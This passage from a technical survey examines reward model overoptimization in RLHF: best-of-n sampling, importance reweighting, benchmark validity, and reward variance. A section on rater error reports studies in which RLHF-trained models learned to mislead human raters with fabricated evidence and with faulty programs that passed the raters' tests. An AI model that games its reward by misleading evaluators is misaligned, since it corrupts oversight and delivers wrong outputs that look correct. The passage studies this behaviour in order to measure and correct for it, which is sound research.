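In the four-type example, the mean objective under best-of-n sampling is 1.67 at n = 4, 1.79 at n = 8, 1.70 at n = 16 and 1.45 at n = 32. To find the decline, a developer could draw 32 responses to each of fifty prompts, keep the one the proxy scores highest for each prompt, and have people judge only those fifty. About 14 of them would be type D. The proxy would have to score 1,600 responses, but the human work would be no more than judging fifty ordinary responses. The test works only if the judges can tell that the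 flattering answer is wrong.

Best-of-n sampling is a reasonable but inexact guide to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods use very different amounts of KL divergence to achieve the same result. The methods looked much more alike when compared by their gold scores at equal proxy scores. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

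In the example, best-of-8 sampling and mild optimization both give a mean proxy score of 2.02, but the mean objective is 1.79 under best-of-8 and 1.50 under mild optimization. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects type D only when type D happens to be in the batch, about 8% of the time. Exponential reweighting also uses the size of the scores, which raises type D's share to 17%. Someone who relied on best-of-n here would overestimate how well training does on the objective.

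Aouad and colleagues approximate the exponentially reweighted policy more directly, without training. They take 8,192 responses from the base policy for each prompt and weight each one by the exponential of its proxy score. Both approaches can only use responses that appear in a practically sized sample from the base policy. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of about 10 nats at n = 60,000, but reaching 20 would take more than a billion responses per prompt. A long training run can go further and produce responses that no such sample would contain.

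For those, the developer needs a trial run, and can limit the compute it takes by training either a smaller policy or the intended policy for a short time. The results from 2022 suggested that a smaller policy would work, since policies of both sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The story-writing experiments suggest that it might not, since a developer who stopped the 8-billion-parameter policy where the 4-billion one had peaked would have trained it for more than twice as long as they should have. Training the intended policy briefly seems safer. The developer can pause at intervals, have people judge a fresh sample, and estimate the covariance between proxy and objective under the current policy, which shows whether the next small step is likely to help.

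The developer can also use each pause to retrain the proxy on the new responses. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to calculate the effect of splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Assuming for simplicity that α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two would add 0.69 × β × d, while going from three to four would add only 0.29 × β × d.

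Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrained the proxy and optimized again. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when they kept the comparisons from every earlier round. For most methods the improvement slowed after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. Each retrained proxy had been trained on the previous policy's responses but not on those of the policy about to be optimized against it, so a developer who works in rounds has to measure agreement again after each one.

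## Can measurements on one distribution be corrected for another?

Collecting new human labels after every round of optimization is expensive, and a developer may already have thousands of labels on the base policy's responses. Reweighting is the standard way to reuse them. If type D makes up 1% of the labeled responses but 17% of the responses the developer cares about, each labeled D response gets a weight of about 17. If this always worked, an evaluator could sample from almost any distribution and compute the results for the others afterward.

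### The reweighted average

Let p(x) be the probability of case x under the distribution the evaluator sampled, and q(x) its probability under the target distribution. Let f(x) be whatever the evaluator measures on each case, such as the objective value of a response. Then

target average = sum of q(x) × f(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × f(x).

The last expression is an average over p, so a sample from p can estimate it. The evaluator multiplies each measurement by its importance weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and averages. Most people also divide by the total weight, because they then need to know the weights only up to a constant factor:

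estimate = (sum of w × f) / (sum of w).

The derivation needs two assumptions. The first, called the support condition, is that any case that can occur under the target can also occur in the sample. Otherwise q(x)/p(x) would have zero in the denominator. The second is that a case has the same label wherever it occurs. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, use "covariate shift" for a change in how often inputs occur that doesn't change the relation between inputs and labels, and they credit the term to Shimodaira.

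Sugiyama and colleagues show how much the correction can help when both assumptions hold. They fitted straight lines to a curve using 150 noisy training points centered on 1, then tested the lines on points centered on 2. When they chose the fitting method's one setting by ordinary cross-validation, which averages the error on held-out training points, the average test error was 0.356. Reweighting the held-out errors before averaging them reduced the test error to 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best possible choice would have given. They knew both distributions exactly, but estimating them from data made the results only slightly worse.

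Weighting can be right for measurement without always being right for training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that with plenty of data, q/p is the best weight for fitting a model that can't represent the truth exactly. Equal weights are best for a model that can. An agreement figure is an average over cases, so an evaluator who wants it for the target distribution has to weight the sample either way.

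### How many labels are left

Reweighting makes an estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. Suppose the measurements have variance σ² and are unrelated to the weights. An ordinary average of m measurements has variance σ²/m, and the weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²)/(sum of w)². The two are equal when

m = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

This m is the effective sample size. In a large sample of n cases, the average of w is close to 1, because the sum of p × (q/p) is the sum of q. The average of w² is close to the sum of q²/p, which is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target and the sampled distribution. Therefore

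effective sample size = n / (1 + χ²).

*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives the same formula from a bound on the estimate's error. According to the paper, the bound is useful only if n is at least 1 + χ².

In the four-type example, 1 + χ² is 4.7 after mild optimization and 42.3 after strong optimization. So 10,000 labels from the base policy are equivalent to about 2,130 labels from the mildly optimized policy and about 240 from the strongly optimized one. About 100 of the 10,000 responses are type D, and after strong optimization they carry 65% of the total weight.

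The formula is only a guide, because measurements are usually related to the weights. For the mean objective, a direct calculation gives about 860 labels after mild optimization and about 430 after strong optimization. The 860 figure is well below 2,130 because type D has both the largest weight and an objective value far from the average of 1.50.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size more for human preference data. If each label compares two independent responses, a pair's weight is the product of the two responses' weights, so the factor 1 + χ² is squared. Ten thousand labeled comparisons from the base policy then have an effective sample size of about 450 after mild optimization and about 6 after strong optimization.

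Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that 1 + χ², the number of real labels needed per effective label, is at least exp(KL divergence). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, one effective label therefore requires at least 22,000 real ones. They also show that when two distributions differ independently and by the same amount in each of d coordinates, this factor equals the factor for one coordinate raised to the power d. If a policy changed each word of a response slightly and independently, with a factor of 1.05 per word, the factor for a 200-word response would be about 17,000. Real changes to a policy are not independent from word to word, but long responses still make reweighting harder.

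An evaluator could reduce the noise by flattening the weights. Sugiyama and colleagues discuss raising them to a power between 0 and 1 during training, which adds some bias but improves stability. For a policy optimized against a proxy, the weights are proportional to exp(proxy/b), so taking their square root gives exp(proxy/(2b)), the weights for a policy with twice the penalty. In the example, doing this for the strongly optimized policy would give the mean objective of the mildly optimized one, 1.50, instead of the true value, 0.70. The estimate would be less noisy, but the evaluator would conclude that optimization had greatly improved the objective when it had actually reduced it.

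### Cases missing from the sample

Reweighting can't reveal type D if the sample contains none, which is more likely than not with fifty base responses. All the weight then goes to A, B and C. If those three types appear in their usual proportions, the estimated mean objective is about 1.81 after mild optimization (the true value is 1.50) and 1.97 after strong optimization (the true value is 0.70). The effective sample size is also misleadingly high. For the strongly optimized policy, it is about 15 when calculated from the observed weights, but the formula with the true divergence gives about 1.

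A developer can usually calculate the probability that each policy gives to a response, and so knows the weights exactly, rather than only up to an unknown constant. This allows a partial check for missing kinds of response, because the weights should average close to 1. In a sample of fifty with no type D, the average would be about 0.36 after strong optimization, which suggests that nearly two-thirds of the optimized policy's responses are of kinds the sample doesn't contain. After mild optimization it would be about 0.83, which could easily be chance. The check can't show what the missing responses are like, but a low average is a good reason to sample some.

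Choosing a better distribution to label in the first place helps more. The table gives the effective sample size of 10,000 labeled responses drawn in three ways.

| Labels drawn from | Worth for the base policy | Worth after mild optimization | Worth after strong optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10,000 | 2,130 | 240 |
| Even coverage of the four types | 7,480 | 4,850 | 4,650 |
| Mildly optimized policy | 1,200 | 10,000 | 3,880 |

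Even coverage does well in every column because it includes 2,500 examples of type D. This helps an evaluator who doesn't yet know how far the optimization will go, but they have to know that type D exists. The mildly optimized policy produces type D examples even if nobody has listed that type, and the labels on its outputs are still quite useful after strong optimization.

### A bound for a changed distribution

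Reweighting requires the weights and unchanged labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assume neither, and get a bound on the error instead of an estimate. Let H be a set of classifiers, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source distribution, where labels are available, and on the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they prove that every h in H satisfies

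ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Two classifiers in H may disagree with each other at different rates on the source and on the target. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of classifiers in H, is ½ d. An evaluator can estimate d without labels. The term λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves.

The proof takes three steps. On the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the error rates of h and h*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

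Measuring λ requires labels from the target, which the evaluator lacks. A large λ means that no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so good results on the source give little reason to expect good results on the target. λ can be large because the labels differ between the two distributions, or because H cannot express a distinction that matters only on the target.

The four-type example shows the second possibility. Suppose H contains only rules that accept responses whose proxy score reaches some threshold, and B and C are the acceptable types. The best rule accepts any score of 1 or more. It is wrong only about type D, which is 1% of base responses and 65% of responses after strong optimization, so λ is 0.01 + 0.65 = 0.66. Since ½ d is 0.69, the bound on the rule's target error is 0.01 + 0.69 + 0.66 = 1.36, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. If H also included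 rules that recognized flattery, λ would be zero and the bound would fall to 0.70, not far above the actual error of 0.65. An evaluator with labels only from the base policy can measure just 0.01 of the 0.66, and so can't tell which case applies.

### Which reward errors matter after reweighting

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, work out what exponential reweighting of the base policy implies for reward models. They study an idealized "single-index" problem, in which each input is a list of independent, normally distributed numbers and the true reward depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction. They train a small neural network that first learns the direction from noisy rewards and then fits how the reward varies along it. They then reweight the base policy by the learned reward as in the four-type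 example, with β in place of b.

Higuchi and colleagues prove that the true reward lost through errors in the learned reward is at most

(2/β) × M × coverage × error.

M is the largest absolute value of the true reward. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true rewards, after subtracting the constant that minimizes it, measured over the reweighted distribution also used for fitting. The coverage factor is large if the deployed policy, or a policy partway between it and the ideal one, often produces cases that are rare in that distribution.

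The constant drops out because adding 5 to every score doesn't change the optimized policy. Errors on high-scoring responses matter far more than errors on low-scoring ones. By this measure, the proxy's error in the four-type example is 0.30 under the base policy and 1.43 under the strongly optimized policy.

The choice of reward for the weights matters, though. One of the paper's two fitting methods weights each example by its observed true reward. If the weights were exp(objective/b) instead of exp(proxy/b), type D would get almost no weight in the example, because its objective value is 0, and the measured error would be 0.01. But the coverage factor would be enormous, because the optimized policy produces type D about 57,000 times as often as the reweighted distribution does. Weighting by the objective emphasizes good responses that the proxy misjudges, so an evaluator who wants to find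 bad responses that the proxy overrates has to look where the proxy's score is high.

The other method takes its weights from an earlier, frozen reward model, which is closer to what developers can do. Its bound contains an extra factor that grows when that model concentrates the weight on a narrow region. In both methods, lowering β makes accurate fitting harder. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β in the first method requires about 45 times as many examples to keep the bound's sampling term the same, even if the coverage factor doesn't change. Higuchi and colleagues therefore suggest choosing β from values that keep the learning error tolerable. These are upper bounds for a simple mathematical model, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the argument for giving more weight to errors on outputs the policy is likely to produce doesn't depend on them.

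### Reward models and verifiers on shifted cases

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment that separated changes in prompts from changes in responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

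| Prompts | Responses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the responses reduced the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Optimization also changes the responses, so it may reduce accuracy too. But this result comes from one small reward model and an artificial shift, and translation may have changed which summary was better. The reward model also became more overconfident on translated responses, so its confidence was a poor indicator of how much accuracy it had lost.

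Later work found that two ways of learning from the same preferences can perform differently after a distribution shift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the resulting probabilities imply a reward for every response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared this implicit reward with an ordinary reward model. The implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary model both in a test that moved from Reddit posts to news articles and in one that used responses from newer language models.

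*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a more mixed result. Implicit rewards did worse when the wording of responses changed, but about as well or better when the subject changed. In one comparison on math problems, accuracy on familiar pairs was almost no help in predicting accuracy after a shift. Two reward models each ordered at least 97% of familiar pairs correctly, but after a shift in wording, one was right 92% of the time and the other 52%. After a shift in subject, both were close to guessing.

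*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers, which accept or reject an answer instead of scoring it. In the study, 15 language models solved problems from 12 benchmarks and then judged one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. They were worse at catching stronger models' mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the share of wrong answers one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers improved.

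Reweighting can correct for some of this variation. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. An evaluator who knows how many hard problems users will bring can reweight the results to match. Adjusting only for the share of wrong answers would be a mistake, because a strong model's wrong answers differ in kind from a weak model's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a verifier's false acceptance rate must be measured on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic errors or another model's.

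During training, the generator is the policy being trained, and its errors can change within a single run. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the reward was agreement with the policy's own majority answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and its error rate on newly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, and in a programming experiment with incomplete tests, the rate of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. For verifiers that check answers against a reference, Gupta and Joshi regard growing error during training as a hypothesis, supported mainly by the experiments without references.

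### When human raters err more on optimized responses

So far the labels have been correct. In practice they often come from people working quickly, whose judgment is also a proxy. Suppose that raters in the four-type example mistake half of all type D responses for good ones and give them a 2. Under the base policy, this raises the average rating only 0.01 above the true value, so the raters look almost perfect. After strong optimization, the same mistake raises the average by 0.65, from a true value of 0.70 to about 1.34. A real loss then looks like a substantial gain, even though the raters are no worse at judging any particular response.

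Even with a perfect sample, reweighting old ratings would estimate how much raters will approve of the new policy's responses, not how good those responses are. Collecting new labels after optimization has the same problem if the same raters provide them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect with real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers checked these verdicts against the correct answers and full test suites. They used two rewards for the question task.

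| Task and reward | Rater error before RLHF | Rater error after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The last two columns use only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase there. The raters hadn't stopped trying either, since they used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs after training.

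After training, the models were more persuasive when wrong. They argued more consistently, invented more convincing evidence, and produced faulty programs that were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people much less often, so the imperfect reward seems to be the cause. The models are small and old by current standards, and raters with more time or better tools might judge more accurately.

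A developer can correct for rater error if they know how large it is. Gupta and Joshi give the relation for verifiers, and it applies equally to people:

share approved = a + (1 − a − r) × share correct,

where a is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve and r is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Suppose raters approve 60% of a trained model's programs and r is 10%. With the approval rate for wrong programs from before training, 29.6%, the formula gives 50% correct. With the rate from after training, 47.9%, it gives 29%. The developer therefore needs to measure a on the trained model's own outputs, by having experts without a time limit, or a much fuller set of tests, check a sample of what the raters judged.

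## Do reward model test scores predict the trained policy?

Developers can choose among dozens of published reward models. Training a policy against each one to find the best would cost far too much, so most developers rely on benchmark scores. Because a benchmark score measures agreement on one particular set of prompts and responses, the four positions differ on which scores to trust.

If even coverage is the right choice, an equally weighted average over many domains should rank reward models correctly for everyone. If deployment weighting is right, scores should predict better when the test prompts resemble those the policy will receive. If worst cases matter most, a reward model's score in its weakest category should be more informative than its average score. If the post-optimization distribution matters most, a test should predict better when its responses resemble the trained policy's,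 and any fixed test should predict the results of light optimization better than those of heavy optimization.

### Choosing among 16 responses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for an evenly weighted benchmark. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused messages from real users. In five of the domains, a reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

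To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict anything useful, Malik's team had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses per prompt, using prompts from seven other benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The quality of a reward model's selections had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, even though other models had written most of the responses in RewardBench 2.

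The setting was favorable, though. The team first tried generating the 16 responses with stronger language models, but so many of the responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They then settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet gone through RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling is also mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the base policy.

### Seventeen training runs

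Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method, and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

Nine of the reward models were well matched to the policy. They started from Tulu models, and their training data included the collection that supplied the PPO prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one.

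Three other reward models were trained on data with flipped preferences. They scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and the policies trained with them finished at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. So the benchmark could be used to identify a poor reward model, but not to choose among adequate ones.

The last five reward models scored well on the benchmark, between 65.6 and 72.9, but produced disappointing policies, between 54.5 and 58.5. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on a different preference dataset, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17 produced a policy that was barely better than the policy before PPO.

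The published scores give the following correlations with RewardBench 2.

| Reward models included | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on flipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine well-matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The 0.72 correlation across all 17 reward models is high because of three that nobody would use, so on its own it overstates how well the benchmark predicts PPO results. A benchmark's predictive power therefore depends on which reward models are compared, just as a proxy's accuracy depends on the cases it is tested on. The −0.26 correlation is probably noise, since the nine policies differ by only 1.2 points.

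In a comparison that isolates the effect of the reward model's starting model, Malik and colleagues trained one Llama-based and two Tulu-based reward models on the same preferences with the same settings. The Llama-based one scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, compared with about 60 for the other two, and was better at best-of-16. But the policy trained against it with PPO finished at 56.4, while the policies trained against the others reached 59.5 and 60.3. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training, so even a fairly close relative was a poor match for the policy.

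The three Llama-based reward models were also the best of all 17 at selecting among the untrained policy's responses, so inaccurate scoring of those responses can't explain PPO's poor results. Either the reward models were inaccurate on the responses that training led to, or their scores gave PPO a weak signal to learn from. Reward models in the study also slightly favored text from the model they had started from. This may have pushed the policy toward text typical of another model, but that is speculation. A second setting of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

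The results probably understate the damage from overoptimization, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which a developer usually couldn't identify.

### Reward models with flipped labels

An experiment from 2024 looked at where the test responses come from. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, are a different team from the one that measured how RLHF misleads raters. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B Instruct on the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the objective while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs to study. For each pair, the team optimized the same Llama model against the proxy and against the objective, and calculated

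share of gain kept = (objective gain from optimizing the proxy) / (objective gain from optimizing the objective itself).

A low share means high regret. The team measured each proxy's accuracy on the first RewardBench, from earlier in 2024. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure of regret was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty.

The team also tested how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. They ranked the resulting policy against the others, with 1 as the best, and reported the average of 1/rank. This was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random. Accuracy therefore helped, but under PPO the choice scored only about as well as always getting the second-best policy, which would give 0.5.

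Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the objective plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved their equations numerically, but the relation simplifies to

real share of the proxy gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of any proxy gain would be real, and at 90%, about nine-tenths would be. The four-type proxy's 98% accuracy under the base policy would imply that over 99% of the gain was real, but its errors are not independent noise. Even with flipped labels, which should mostly add noise, some results departed from the formula. With proxies of similar accuracy, the objective barely declined in some pairings and clearly declined in others.

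### Whose responses should the test contain?

Wen and colleagues then replaced RewardBench's responses with responses from a single model and measured accuracy again. The table shows how well each version predicted regret.

| Source of test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, the model to be optimized | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
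| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Responses from the model to be optimized gave the best prediction for PPO and the worst for best-of-n, but the differences were small compared with the variation among test sets (about 0.03 to 0.05 for the single-model versions). These results are evidence against the idea that a test must use the policy's own responses. They only partly test the post-optimization position, because the responses came from the policy before optimization.

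The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked several responses to each prompt by their score on the objective and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted regret best on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-n, and on pairs of a good and a middling response for PPO. They suggest that PPO pushes the policy further up the ranking, so the proxy's accuracy on good responses becomes more important, as the post-optimization position predicts.

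However, sorting by the objective can miss bad responses that the proxy scores highly. In the four-type example, the good responses are type C and the middling ones type B, and the proxy always orders those correctly. It would score 100% on a test made of such pairs, but the test would leave out the flattering type D, which ranks lowest on the objective. To find type D, an evaluator would have to sort by the proxy's scores as well.

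Malik and colleagues found that reward models from outside the policy's lineage did badly, while Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses in the test. Both results can hold, because Malik and colleagues varied the origin of the reward model and kept the test fixed, whereas Wen and colleagues varied the origin of the test responses and used only reward models that had started from the same Llama model as the policy. A developer may therefore need a reward model from the policy's lineage without needing a test made of the policy's responses.

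Malik and colleagues call a reward model "on-policy" if it comes from the same lineage as the policy, which adds to the confusion because the term usually describes responses that the policy wrote.

The evidence on prompts is mixed. Under best-of-n, the correlation with regret on math was 0.61 for accuracy on math prompts and at most 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. This supports matching the test prompts to the intended use. Under PPO, accuracy on math prompts correlated only weakly with regret on math (0.15), and accuracy on safety prompts did better (0.31). Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO, which trains a single policy on all of them. But the correlation for PPO steadily weakened as they rewrote more of the test prompts, so some resemblance between the test prompts and the policy's prompts still seems to help.

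### Harder pairs and human votes

Some researchers suspected that the first RewardBench was too easy. Such benchmarks often take the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. For most prompts, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both responses, with an error in one of them. It included each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the hardest comparisons, the correct response had a plainer style than the wrong one, and the reward model with the best overall score chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

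Liu and colleagues checked RM-Bench against policies trained with PPO. Its scores correlated 0.55 with the policies' results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench (p = 0.51). These figures come from only four reward models. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably the four models on three kinds of task, which are not independent. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The team also used accuracy on the hardest comparisons for math and safety but on same-style pairs for programming, a sensible choice that may have raised RM-Bench's correlation.

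Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgment as the outcome. They had nine leading reward models each rank 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then used DPO to train a copy of Llama to prefer the top-ranked response over a lower-ranked one. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers, and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama, though by less than the margin of error.

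The researchers compared these results with scores on their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena and problems whose answers a program can check. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Among these strong reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench tended to go with a less popular policy.

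This result is the clearest support for deployment weighting. The benchmark votes, the votes on the trained policies, and most of the training prompts came from the same website. That overlap also means the result may not carry over to a policy with different users.

Frick and colleagues also found some support for the adversarial position. When they summarized each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so the rise is very weak evidence. They also examined a dozen measures across a dozen domains, and the highest correlation among so many tends to be an overestimate. Their policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses, which allows less overoptimization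 than PPO does.

Newer benchmarks have not solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. Its rank correlation with policy quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two other benchmarks scored between 0.03 and 0.14, but the comparison covered only six reward models and used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A random ordering of six would reach 0.37 or higher about a quarter of the time. The paper defends its rankings by noting that each accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per domain, which makes the individual scores reliable but doesn't make up for having so few reward models.

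Reward models with similar test scores can also produce policies that perform very differently. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of only giving a score. The two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, performed similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general knowledge, science, programming and instruction following.

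### What accuracy leaves out

Overoptimization is one way a reward model with a good test score can produce a bad policy. Razin and colleagues identify another, which can occur even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on how far apart the scores are, and that distance matters a great deal for policy gradient methods.

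At each step, these methods raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the others. The size of the change depends on how far a response's score is from the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy barely changes.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

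time ≥ c × V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor c depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds for the true objective as well as for the reward model's own score. A thousandfold smaller variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the initial gradient small, but the gradient might still have grown quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues rule this out in the difficult part of their proof, where they show that the higher derivatives are small too.

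A variation on the four-type example shows how a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still have a very low variance. Type E, a brilliant answer that the policy writes once in a billion attempts, replaces type D, and the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both reward models in the table rank all four types correctly and use the same range from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C | E | Reward variance |
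|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.067 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.00006 |

Both reward models have 100% accuracy on every distribution, but the minimum training time is about ten times longer with the second. Nearly all of its reward range separates E from the other outputs, which doesn't help a policy that almost never writes E.

Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the objective rise arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above everything else and puts nearly all the other pairs in the wrong order. The policy soon learns to write that response, and how soon depends on how likely the response was at the start. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate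 adjustable number for each possible response, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples.

At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't mean that accurate reward models are bad for training. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This is one reason to expect benchmark accuracy to predict best-of-n results better than PPO results, as Malik and colleagues and Wen and colleagues found.

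### Variance and accuracy in practice

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the objective. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's responses and responses from other models. They built a sixth by compressing the objective's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance of the six.

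After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in the objective had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

The artificial sixth reward model strongly influences these figures. Among the five ordinary ones, accuracy on the policy's own responses ranged from 59% to 66% and ranked them in the same order as variance did, so a developer could have used either measure to choose among them. Accuracy on other models' responses ranked them in nearly the opposite order. The reward model with the most variance was the least accurate on those responses, at 63%, and the one with the least variance was the most accurate, at 76%. A developer who relied on a benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore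 have chosen the wrong reward model.

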